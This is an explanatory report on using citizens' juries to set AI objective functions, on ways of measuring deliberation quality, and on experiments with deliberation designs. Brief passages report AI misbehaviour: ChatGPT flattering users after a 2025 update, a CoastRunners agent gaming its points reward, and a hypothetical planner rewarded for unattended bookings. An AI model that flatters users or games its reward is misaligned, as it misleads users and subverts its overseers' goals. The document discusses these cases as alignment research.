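# Citizens' juries on AI: testing how they deliberate and turning their value judgements into objective functions

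## Citizens' juries, and what an objective function is

A citizens' jury, a practice from local democracy, is a small group of people chosen by lottery who spend several days learning about a public question and then answer it together. In mathematics and computer science, an objective function is a formula that gives each possible outcome or policy a number, so that an algorithm can search for the option with the highest one. Somebody has to decide what objective an AI system should pursue, and some researchers would like citizens' verdicts to settle at least part of that.

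A jury can offer a normative judgement here, which is a judgement about what ought to happen or what matters more, rather than a prediction of what will happen. *Citizens' Jury*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, recommends the method for controversial questions of value, especially where knowledge is contested.

### How a citizens' jury works

Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in Minnesota devised the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. Political scientists class it as a mini-public, in which a small group that resembles a population learns about a question and discusses it before judging. Escobar and Elstub (2017), in *Forms of Mini-publics*, trace the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who imagined a "minipopulus" that would deliberate on behalf of everyone else. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies,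 counted 716 deliberative processes across 28 countries between 1979 and 2023.

Before a citizens' jury meets, a public authority usually picks the topic, writes the question (the "charge") and says how it will respond to the answer. According to Participedia's *Citizens' Jury* (2010), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, the authority should have little or no part in running the jury. An independent organiser runs it instead, often under a committee whose members hold opposing views on the topic.

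Jurors are chosen by lottery, known as sortition, usually with quotas so that the group matches the population. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD study, describes a common two-stage version. The organiser posts 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to a random part of the population. Those who accept enter a second draw, which fills quotas for characteristics such as age and place of residence. The Jefferson Center also balances its juries by education, race and political affiliation. It prefers 15 to 24 jurors, which is enough for diversity but few enough that quieter people still get heard. Some selection algorithms also make each volunteer's chance of a seat known. Jurors are normally paid, which helps people who could not otherwise spare the days.

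Organisers send jurors an information pack before the first meeting. The first day is for introductions and an overview. Some organisers add exercises in critical thinking, because jurors will receive a lot of technical and often conflicting material in a short time. Jurors then hear from witnesses, some of whom give neutral background while others argue for a position and have to defend it under the jurors' questions. In some juries, members choose witnesses from a list or ask for a perspective they think is missing.

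After the hearings, the jurors discuss what they heard, in small groups or all together. Facilitators keep the discussion on topic and draw in those who have said little. The aim is a considered judgement, which is the view a person holds after learning the relevant facts and weighing other people's reasons.

Juries reach a verdict by consensus or by vote. Many require a supermajority, generally 70% or more, to pass a recommendation, and some also publish a minority report. In South Australia, a jury of 350 people, far more than usual, published one on nuclear fuel storage. Two thirds of the jurors rejected a storage facility outright, and the remaining third wanted the discussion to continue. Verdicts are nearly always advisory. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* sets a stronger rule, requiring commissioning bodies to follow the recommendations or explain why they haven't.

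### Assemblies, polls, focus groups and surveys

Names vary by country. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because they were designed as juries. The averages in the first three rows below come from the same chapter, which draws on 289 processes that public authorities had commissioned by 2020. The last two rows describe ordinary research practice.

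| Form | People | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 on average; 12 to 24 in the original design | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Each person's survey answers, before and after |
| Focus group | Usually under a dozen | An hour or two | A researcher's account of how people talk about a subject |
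| Opinion survey | Often 1,000 or more | Minutes | Percentages |

The average jury is larger than Crosby's because Canadian and Australian organisers tend to seat 36 to 45 people. They also tend to spread the meetings over several weekends. An assembly follows the same phases as a jury but takes much longer, and it usually considers constitutional or electoral questions.

A deliberative poll, a method James Fishkin developed in 1988, records a separate answer from each participant, whereas a citizens' jury produces a single text with reasons. Participants in a poll answer the same private survey before and after they hear experts and talk in small groups, and nobody asks them to agree. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens in this way to consider two half-built nuclear reactors, and resumed construction when they favoured it. The difference matters to anyone who wants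 to build a formula, because it can be hard to recover what each juror thought from the jury's text.

Focus groups discuss a topic but normally hear no witnesses and reach no verdict. Surveys involve neither discussion nor briefing, and Escobar and Elstub repeat the standard criticism that they can capture opinions on matters people have hardly thought about. However, surveys measure how many people hold a view, which a jury of 20 cannot do with any precision.

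### Two goals and one number

Suppose a health service has a mobile clinic and ten working days a month to divide between a town and a remote valley. In a day the clinic can treat 30 patients in town but only 12 in the valley, where people live far apart and have no other doctor. The service has two goals, to treat many people and to reach those without care. Planning software needs them in one number, for instance:

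score = town patients + *w* × valley patients

The weight *w* is a number that sets how much of one good may be traded for another. If *w* is 2, treating one valley patient counts as much as treating two in town.

| Days in valley | Town patients | Valley patients | Score if *w* = 2 | Score if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 210 | 36 | 282 | 318 |
| 5 | 150 | 60 | 270 | 330 |
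| 10 | 0 | 120 | 240 | 360 |

At a weight of 2, a valley day is worth 24 points and a town day 30, so the best plan keeps the clinic in town all month. At a weight of 3, a valley day is worth 36, so the best plan never sends it to town. The switch at 2.5 is abrupt because the tenth day in a place adds as many points as the first. Under a formula with diminishing returns, the best plan could split the month. Choosing between the two formulas is also a value judgement, though it looks like a technical choice.

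A constraint is a condition every acceptable plan must meet, however high it scores. Suppose the service must spend at least three days in the valley. With the weight at 2, the best permitted plan is now seven days in town and three in the valley, which treats 246 people instead of 300. The service must keep those three days however many more patients it could treat in town. Rights work like this in many moral theories. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, made this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which much of the later discussion builds on. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist being added up against the general benefit, and doubts that engineers could easily guarantee respect for them in a system that learns by maximising a score.

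The clinic software can check every plan because there are only eleven ways to allocate whole days. A chatbot has far too many possible replies to check, so its developers train it by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that scored higher. A clinic planner trained this way would receive a reward of 318 points for a month with three valley days if *w* were 3. But if the service counted booked appointments because attendance is harder to record, the planner could receive full reward for valley patients who never turned up.

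### Who sets the weights now

Developers already choose numbers like *w*, mostly without public discussion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how such choices affect a model. In training, the company scores ChatGPT's replies on several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. In April 2025 an update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts, and the company started withdrawing the update within days.

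Gabriel thought it unlikely that engineers could solve the technical problems first and load in values afterwards, because the methods suit some values better than others. A system built to maximise a total fits utilitarian ethics, which seeks the greatest overall happiness, more easily than it fits an ethics of rights. If a system instead learns values from human behaviour, someone must still decide whose behaviour it learns from, and that behaviour may be wrong.

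Gabriel argued that even if a philosopher found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree, because evidence and argument would not persuade them all. Building the theory into powerful technology would impose it on everyone else. The task is therefore to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, possibly for different reasons.

A citizens' jury is an obvious candidate for finding such principles, but Gabriel does not single it out, and part of his argument is a reason not to rely on a jury alone. He holds that wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice an acceptable target for AI, so a jury's verdict might need outside limits.

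Public deliberation on AI has already been tried. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites "alignment assemblies", organised with Anthropic and OpenAI, on what the public wants from AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced systems should develop. Such an assembly would produce a political decision that nobody would need to turn into a formula.

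### Five steps from jury to system

When the goal is a formula, the process has five steps: choose the jurors, run the deliberation, record the verdict, express it mathematically, and train or optimise the system. For example, the health service might put its clinic question to a jury of 20.

Selection can go wrong once the invitations are sent, because only people who reply can enter the second draw. As Escobar and Elstub note of citizens' assemblies, this means the members are not strictly a random sample. Those who reply may be unusually interested in the topic, and quotas for age and gender do not correct for that. Chance also matters in a group this small. If one resident in twenty lives in the valley, a purely random jury of 20 has a 36% probability (0.95 to the power of 20) of including nobody from there. A quota would guarantee the valley a seat, but would leave one juror to explain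 the valley to the other nineteen.

The deliberation depends on what the jurors hear. If every witness manages a hospital in town, the jurors may never learn what a missed visit means in the valley. According to Participedia, skewed information can prejudice the outcome. Even suspected bias does damage. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* reports that people perceived the South Australian process on nuclear waste as biased, and that the state convened no citizens' jury afterwards. Without good facilitation, confident speakers can also dominate the discussion. Researchers have developed measures of deliberative quality to detect these failures.

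Suppose all this goes well and the jurors write that the valley should get "its fair share" of the clinic. They may have agreed only on the phrase. A fair share could mean time in proportion to population, which is half a day a month, or equal time, which is five days. It could also mean equal numbers of patients, about 86 in each place, which takes a little over seven days. Gabriel saw the same problem in published codes of AI ethics, where everyone endorses "fairness" but some mean fair procedures and others mean a fair distribution of gains and losses.

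The fourth step is mathematical. It needs elicitation, meaning the questions and calculations that put a person's values into usable form, and an aggregation rule, which combines several people's judgements into one. If three jurors would set *w* at 1, 2 and 6, the clinic spends the whole month in the valley under their average, 3, but stays in town under their median, 2. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives a general form of this step, in which each juror is a function that scores a response and a "welfare function" combines the scores into one. Once these functions are known, the rest "reduces to" maximising a reward. "Jury" there means a modelled set of people who rate a system's outputs, not citizens who have heard witnesses, and the paper leaves open whom to represent and how to estimate each juror's function.

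Fidelity is the degree to which an objective function ranks cases as the jury would on reflection. One way to protect it is to ask the people whose views were translated into the objective to check the result. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a language model drafted written objectives from a dialogue with members of the public, and mental health professionals corrected the drafts. The public then voted on the corrected text in a second dialogue, which could reveal any drift from what people had first asked for. This process covers the step from public views to written objectives, but it did not start with a citizens' jury.

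Even when an objective is faithful, training can produce the wrong behaviour if the reward is only a proxy for that objective. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its developers rewarded it for points, so it circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race. The clinic planner with its unattended bookings would be doing the same thing.

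Only this last step is mainly a matter of machine learning. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) split the problem of aligning AI with human values into defining those values, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. They pointed out that the first two depend on human psychology. Asking people whether they prefer A or B may give worse answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Researchers can find out whether it does, and for whom, only by experiment. Irving and Askell proposed running such experiments with people playing the part of the AI, so that the work need not wait for better machines.

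They wrote mainly about one person's values, which they considered hard enough. A jury adds interaction between people and many design features, which are the things an organiser can vary, such as who takes part, what jurors are told, who facilitates and how the jury decides. An experimenter can change one feature, hold the others fixed and compare the resulting judgements, provided there is some way to tell which judgements are better.

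## How to tell whether a deliberation went well

Researchers can't check a jury's value judgement against a known correct answer, but they can measure how jurors argued, what they learned, how their opinions changed and who controlled the proceedings. Which of these matters most depends on why the jury was consulted.

### Better results or a right to a say

Reasons for asking the public can be instrumental (the results will be better) or non-instrumental (people have a right to a say, whatever the results). Steingrüber and Baum (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They compare letting affected people decide how a system should behave with leaving the decision to ethics experts.

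One instrumental argument for public input is that people know best what is good for them. Experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, and members of those groups would be unlikely to disadvantage themselves. But people sometimes appear to vote against their own interests, and supporters of public input still have to show that it avoids bias better than experts do.

Another argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on questions with a correct answer. If 21 jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 83% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each juror's chance is 40%, the majority of 21 will be right only 17% of the time. Jurors who have spent days hearing the same witnesses don't vote independently, although weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence.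 The theorem could also apply to a vote among experts. And because it assumes that a correct answer exists, people who turned to the public because they doubted there was one can't easily rely on it.

Someone who wants a deliberation to produce better results should test what jurors learned and how well they reasoned, while someone who believes people have a right to a say should check who had a chance of a seat, whether everyone could speak and who wrote the final text. Twenty brilliant people hand-picked by a developer might pass the first test by reasoning well but fail the second because nobody else had a say.

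Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, divide the reasons further. Their non-instrumental values are equal standing, public control over those who hold power, and political participation as part of a good life. Their instrumental values are reconciling competing interests, letting people change one another's preferences, and pooling what people know. These need different tests too. Organisers who want reconciliation should ask the losing side whether it accepts the result, but acceptance is little evidence that the jury pooled its knowledge well. Lazar and Manuali think equality and public control matter much more when a state uses force than when a chatbot needs rules for conversation, so not every jury on AI needs the same scrutiny.

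### The argument from coercion

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising non-instrumental argument is about coercion, because AI systems more often restrict what people can do than give them orders. Because people disagree about morality, as Gabriel emphasised, a developer can't justify a system's rules simply by showing that they are correct. A democratic procedure might justify them. The argument needs four premises.

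The first premise is that developers can coerce people through an AI's rules. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat but its owner can easily buy it elsewhere, the developer hasn't coerced them, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. The premise becomes plausible if that assistant is the standard way to shop and is hard to avoid.

The second premise is that such coercion would be unjustified. Coercion normally needs a justification, and moral uncertainty removes the simplest one. But someone that uncertain about morality might also doubt that coercion is wrong. A defender of the premise can answer that people are surer of some moral claims than of others. Experts might also be able to justify coercion despite their uncertainty by using a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", under which they would weight each moral theory by its plausibility and pick the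 option with the highest weighted score. The defender then has to fault the rule or show that it offers the wrong kind of justification.

The third premise is that a democratic procedure can justify the coercion. Every such procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some of the people affected could reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to regulate a system, and adding rules to fill the gaps would bring back the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum regard these as problems to answer rather than as refutations. A citizens' jury has the further difficulty that the justification depends on everyone affected having a say, while choosing jurors by lottery gives most people only a chance of having one.

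The last premise is that experts could not prevent the coercion themselves. Perhaps they could, if several assistants with different values remained available and nobody depended on just one. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

### Scoring the discussion

Political scientists developed the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) to score what people say in parliamentary debates. In their instructions for coders, *Appendix* (2009), Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues ask them to rate each speech act separately in seven categories and justify every rating. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the index to group discussions, using seven categories: level of justification, content of justification, respect for groups, respect for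 other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, efforts to build consensus, and engagement in the conversation.

On the original scale for level of justification, a demand without a reason scores 0. "Send the clinic to the valley, because people there are old" scores 1, since the speaker has not explained why age matters. Adding that old people can't drive to town, and so go untreated, completes the argument and raises the score to 2. A speaker who gives two complete justifications scores 3.

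The index's main weakness is that it measures how people talk, not whether their reasons are true or whether they have missed something. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have set no threshold between high and low quality, so a score is mostly useful for comparisons.

Coders can also disagree. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues asked four graduate students whether each of 40 statements supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral. All four agreed on only 37.5% of the statements, even though this task is simpler than scoring a justification. Even when coders agree, they may not be measuring deliberation, as Steiner and colleagues concede in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009).

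*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) offers evidence that measures like the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) might not measure every aspect of good deliberation. Groups of AI models averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the DQI, close to the 2.98 averaged by people in a European deliberative poll. But the models' gains on the Deliberative Reason Index were only about 30% of those in human assemblies.

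*Developing and applying a deductive coding framework* (Scott, Sims and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for assessing citizens' juries in particular. Coders start from the goals a jury is supposed to achieve and search the transcript for evidence that it met each one.

### Comparing reasons with choices

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) tests whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on the options. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, have participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a handful of policies, privately, before and after deliberating. The researchers then compare every pair of participants. They calculate one correlation, *r*, between the two people's ratings of the considerations, and another, *q*, between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the opposite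 order. In Flechtner's compact form:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |*r* − *q*| over all pairs

Suppose three jurors each rank four considerations and four options for the clinic. Their rankings of the considerations stay the same, but one juror, Ben, changes his ranking of the options.

| Pair | *r* | *q* before | Gap before | *q* after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
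| Ana and Carl | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Carl | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| DRI | | | 0.20 | | 0.73 |

Ana and Carl want opposite things throughout, but their gap is zero because they also disagree about every consideration. The score rises because Ben, who sees the issue much as Ana does, comes to want much the same things as her. In a real case, the score of a 12-member jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

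The index treats a small gap between *r* and *q* as consistency, so it can count meaningless answers as consistent. If two people's responses are unrelated on both lists, *r* and *q* are both near zero and the gap is small. In simulations reported in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026), random answers scored about 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. These figures come from a version of the index that compares two halves of a group rather than pairs of people, so they may not apply directly to a jury.

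Veri's correction discounts cases in which both correlations are below 0.2. It changed scores little in real deliberations. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, for example, the final score fell from 0.54 to 0.52. The formula as printed shrinks the gap between the correlations, which would raise the score, so the reported falls make sense only if the discount applies to the consistency instead. Researchers can also use Umbelino and Veri's software package *deliberr* (2026) to run a permutation test, which measures how often shuffled answers score at least as high as the real ones.

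A more basic limit is that the DRI depends on what its survey includes. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of considerations and options must both be complete. If no statement mentions missed visits in the valley, the DRI can't show whether jurors took them into account.

### Tracking knowledge and opinions

Knowledge gain is the share of factual questions a juror answers correctly after deliberating, minus the share before. Someone who goes from three correct answers out of ten to six has gained 30 percentage points. But if the same people write the briefing and the quiz, a juror can score well by learning only one side of the issue. Some organisers instead ask jurors how knowledgeable they feel, which partly measures confidence.

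Opinions are harder to interpret. Suppose five jurors rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they support giving the valley half the clinic's time. Here are two ways their discussion might end:

| Juror | Before | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Dina | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ed | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
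| Kendall's tau | | 1 | 0.2 |

The mean does not change in either ending, even though Ana and Ed moved a long way in ending B. Variance, which measures disagreement, is the sum of the jurors' squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of jurors minus one. It falls by 75% in both endings. Neither measure can distinguish a jury in which everyone moved a little towards the middle from one in which people changed sides.

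Goyal and colleagues make that distinction with Kendall's rank correlation, or tau. They take every pair of jurors and check whether the one who was more supportive before is still more supportive afterwards. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, all divided by the total number of pairs. Five jurors make ten pairs. In ending A, all ten keep their order, so tau is 1. In ending B, six keep it and four reverse it, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and regard it as a possible sign that people reconsidered, whereas ending A could be simple conformity.

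They also measure whether people with extreme views softened them, using the negative of the correlation between starting opinions and changes in opinion. Ending A scores 1 and ending B scores 0.88. But random answers to both surveys would score about 0.71, so a high score alone is little evidence that extreme views softened.

Tau has the same problem, because careless answers also change people's rank order. In an online poll across 32 countries, the median tau was 0.25 among people who deliberated and 0.30 among people who only took the survey twice. Without that comparison group, researchers would have attributed far too much of the change to deliberation. A single jury is also too small to reveal a difference of 0.05, since tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 if 20 jurors answered at random. Good deliberation also doesn't always lower tau. If every juror learns the same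 important fact and moves up two points, tau stays at 1 because their order hasn't changed.

Organisers usually also ask participants to rate the process, and report the share who agree with statements such as "I felt that my opinions were respected by the group". These ratings can reveal discomfort that nobody voiced in the room. However, people may prefer validation to challenge, so satisfaction can conflict with quality, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) warn in *Position* about AI tools for deliberation.

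### Auditing the process

In 2021 the OECD published evaluation guidelines that focus on how organisers run a deliberation. The criteria for the design include an unbiased question, transparency and fair selection. The criteria for the members' experience include neutral facilitation, a broad range of evidence, equal chances to speak and freedom from interference.

The guidelines give little practical advice on checking all this, so *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) turns them into a framework called C-JuRI (Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement). It has 14 criteria divided into 77 items, and evaluators look for evidence on each item in questionnaires, transcripts or planning documents. To assess the quality of judgement, for example, they ask jurors whether they were comfortable with the level of disagreement and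 search the transcripts for people weighing trade-offs.

Frost and colleagues piloted C-JuRI on a jury they had run in Australia in 2023, in which 28 people considered the use of AI in healthcare. They found evidence that the jury met 67 of the 77 items, though 11 of those left room for improvement. Nearly a third of the jurors felt short of time, and three did not think everyone had an equal opportunity to speak. The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, though this was self-reported.

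The jury failed three items, all about disclosure. The organisers did not publish the names of the expert group that influenced the design, tell jurors who chose the evidence, or require those who chose it to declare conflicts of interest publicly. Another item did not apply, and Frost and colleagues wrote the remaining six too late to ask the jurors. Those six include whether the question was biased, whether facilitators pushed jurors towards a conclusion and whether the evidence covered everything important. The pilot was therefore weakest on outside influence, which is one of the main things an audit should detect.

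The result of 67 out of 77 also shouldn't be read as a grade. The items are not equally important, and for some of them the evaluators selected only the one or two best examples from more than 30 hours of recordings, so one good exchange could satisfy an item even if most of the discussion was poor. Three of the four evaluators had helped run the jury, and Frost and colleagues recommend adding an independent observer where resources allow.

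### Three hard cases

If the clinic jury hears only from managers of town hospitals, the jurors may still be polite, explain their views and enjoy the experience. Their DQI scores and their own ratings would then be high, and they would do well on a quiz based on the hospitals' briefing. The DRI may rise too. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that jurors could absorb a framework from experts and so become more consistent, but consider this unlikely when jurors hear diverse perspectives, which these jurors do not. An audit of the witness list would reveal that the evidence was one-sided, and a quiz written by a doctor from the valley might too.

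In another jury, two confident members want the clinic to stay in town and the rest give in. Variance falls, just as it would if the two had persuaded everyone. The DRI can reveal this if people have changed only their choices. With an average *r* of 0.2 and an average *q* of 0.9, and a similar gap in every pair, the DRI would be about −0.4. If jurors also adopt the dominant pair's view of the considerations, it rises instead. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that jurors answer in private and so have little reason to conform. But someone worn down over several days may still hold the new opinion in private.

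If everyone moved partway towards the middle, Kendall's tau would be 1, which would at least raise the suspicion of conformity. But tau doesn't detect complete conformity. Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a small random number to each person's answers, so if jurors who began with different views all finish on the same number, their final order is random. Tau would then average about zero, which looks like thorough reconsideration. Anonymous ratings and a transcript showing who spoke, and who stopped objecting, would be better evidence of whether jurors conformed.

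Finally, suppose half the jurors still want to treat as many patients as possible and the other half put people without a doctor first, but each side can explain the other's reasons. Variance stays high, so an organiser who defines success as consensus would count the jury as a failure. The jury would earn credit on the DQI for its justifications and its respect towards counterarguments, and its DRI could be close to 1, as it can be for Ana and Carl. But two hostile camps that arrived with fixed beliefs, and preferences that matched those beliefs, could also have a DRI close to 1 before anyone spoke. To tell these juries apart, an evaluator needs the scores from before the deliberation and a transcript showing whether each side answered the other's arguments.

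## What experiments on deliberation designs have found

An evaluator can score a jury on all of these measures without knowing why it scored as it did. To learn whether jurors should prepare in writing, or decide unanimously, researchers have to compare groups that differ only in that feature. They have rarely done this with full citizens' juries. Most experiments use small groups who type to one another online for an hour or less.

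### What a control group adds

Suppose that before a jury meets, 40% of jurors want the valley to have half the clinic's time, and afterwards 55% do. The 15-point rise may not be due to discussion, because the jurors also read a briefing, heard witnesses, answered the same survey twice and perhaps followed the news.

Some people change their answers when they are simply asked again. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some participants gave their opinion of a policy, watched a seven-minute video about something unrelated, and gave their opinion again. About 17% of them changed their answer. In the 32-country online poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed, people who only took the survey twice gave answers that were closer together the second time on 69 of the 71 questions.

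A control group reveals how much would have changed anyway. The researcher assigns volunteers at random either to the jury or to a group that only answers the surveys, so the two groups should be alike on average. To separate information from discussion, the researcher needs another group that reads the briefing and hears the witnesses but never discusses them. For the clinic, the results might be:

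| Group | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Briefing and witnesses, no discussion | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Full jury | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

The full jury's effect is 11 points, because 4 of the 15 would have happened anyway. Information accounts for 8 of those 11 points and discussion for the other 3. Without the middle row, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of information from that of discussion.

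### Why researchers must count juries

Twelve people who sit in the same room for four days hear the same jokes, the same mistakes and the same persuasive neighbour. Their answers afterwards tend to be more alike than those of 12 strangers, so each extra juror adds less information than an extra stranger would. Statisticians measure this with the within-jury correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between juries. The number of independent people who would carry as much information is:

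effective number = people / (1 + (jury size − 1) × correlation)

With 240 jurors in 20 juries of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1. The 240 jurors therefore carry about as much information as 114 independent people. Adding juries helps much more than enlarging them:

| Design | Jurors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 juries of 12 | 240 | 114 |
| 20 juries of 24 | 480 | 145 |
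| 40 juries of 12 | 480 | 229 |

However large they were, 20 juries could never be worth more than 200 independent people at this correlation.

If 10 of the 20 juries used one design and 10 used another, a test that treated the 240 jurors as independent would wrongly show a difference about 18% of the time if none existed, instead of the intended 5%. A test that accounted for the grouping of jurors into juries would reliably detect only a large difference, of about half a standard deviation. If the outcome is measured for the whole group, as a Deliberative Reason Index score is, 20 juries provide only 20 observations.

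### Preparing people before they talk

The DeepMind experiment was large enough to treat the group as the unit of analysis. The researchers recruited 1,465 Americans online, of whom 1,173 completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, making work a condition of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, everyone read the same short, neutral summary and stated an opinion.

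The groups differed in how their members spent the next seven minutes. In 128 groups, each person talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to stay neutral and ask questions. It asked people to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. In 132 groups, people answered much the same questions alone, in writing. In the other 131 groups, people watched the unrelated video. Then each group discussed its policy in an anonymous text chat.

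The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than the video groups, and 0.27 higher than the groups that reflected in writing. The writing and video groups did not differ detectably. The 0.31 difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. It equals 0.23 points per message, as if roughly one message in four had moved up one step on one of the index's scales. If the true effect is this size, a simple comparison in an exact repeat, with about 130 groups in each condition, would detect it only about 70% of the time.

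It is less clear what the chatbot improved. The researchers compared each pair of the three conditions on the index's seven categories, for 21 comparisons in total. Only one passed the usual 5% threshold. People who had talked to the chatbot justified their views more fully than people who had reflected in writing. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 comparisons.

A language model, Google's Gemma 4, scored the messages because it was impractical for people to rate more than 10,000 of them. It scored each message three times, and its scores were very stable. People also rated 108 of the messages, with three raters for each. On total scores, the correlation between the human consensus and the model was 0.70, which is reasonable for a comparison of averages. But the two totals were within one point of each other on only 48% of the relevant messages, and on respect for groups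 the correlation was just 0.05, partly because nearly every message got the same score there. A more serious problem is that Gemma 4 had also run the chatbot. If people picked up phrasing from the chatbot that the model then scored highly, the benefit would look larger than it was. A second Google model agreed closely with Gemma 4 on the groups' scores, which is some reassurance, though the two may have similar biases.

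The benefit was 0.38 standard deviations in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start and close to zero in the 88 one-sided groups. This makes sense, as people who already agree have little use for an opponent's reasoning, but the topic may also explain part of the gap. The researchers did not create one-sided groups on purpose. They ran short of people with opposing views on two of the policies, so 53% of the public broadcasting groups were one-sided but none of the Medicaid groups were. The estimate for one-sided groups is also too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as in the other groups.

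The chatbot hardly affected people's final opinions, which may be the more important result for turning verdicts into an objective function. Opinions moved by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with written reflection and 0.79 with the video, all in the same direction. The chatbot mainly changed when people moved. About 30% changed their answer while talking to it, against 17% during the video, and the video groups then caught up during the discussion. If the researchers had set a weight from the final opinions, it would have been much the same in all three conditions, even though the conversation was better in one of them.

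An AI assistant that suggested messages during divisive online conversations produced a similar pattern. In a randomised trial reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in each conversation could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. Their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy.

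### Information or discussion

What people learn may change their conclusions even if better conversation doesn't. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found that the attitudes of the Daintree jury, whose DRI score rose so sharply, changed more while jurors were receiving information than during the formal discussion afterwards. Their explanation is that people do much of their deliberating privately, as they take in and weigh evidence.

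According to Participedia, the jurors visited the road, the Bloomfield Track, on the first day and heard from engineers and from local and Indigenous communities over the next two days. On the last day they discussed their conclusions and wrote a report. They completed surveys at the start, after hearing the witnesses, and at the end. Closing the road went from the least popular of five options to the most popular.

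*Experts and evidence* (Roberts et al., 2020) cites this result and one other study to support the general claim that information influences participants' opinions more than anything else does. This result is weak support for such a general claim because it comes from a single jury with no control group. Information also had the advantage of coming first, when the jurors had the most left to learn, and of taking up most of the four days. The information phase included some discussion too, since the jurors could question witnesses and presumably talked over lunch. A proper test would give some juries the evidence without any discussion, as in the clinic table.

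The DeepMind experiment can't show how much the information changed opinions, because participants first stated theirs after reading the summary. In the video groups, opinions moved by 0.24 points while people watched and by 0.70 during the discussion. Discussion can evidently change minds once people have read the basics, but a short summary gives them much less information than two days of witnesses.

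Goyal and colleagues analysed two far larger experiments, both online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll was about bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and the 2023 poll was about generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to serve as controls. Those who deliberated read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and put questions to expert panels. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls, and the 2023 poll had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

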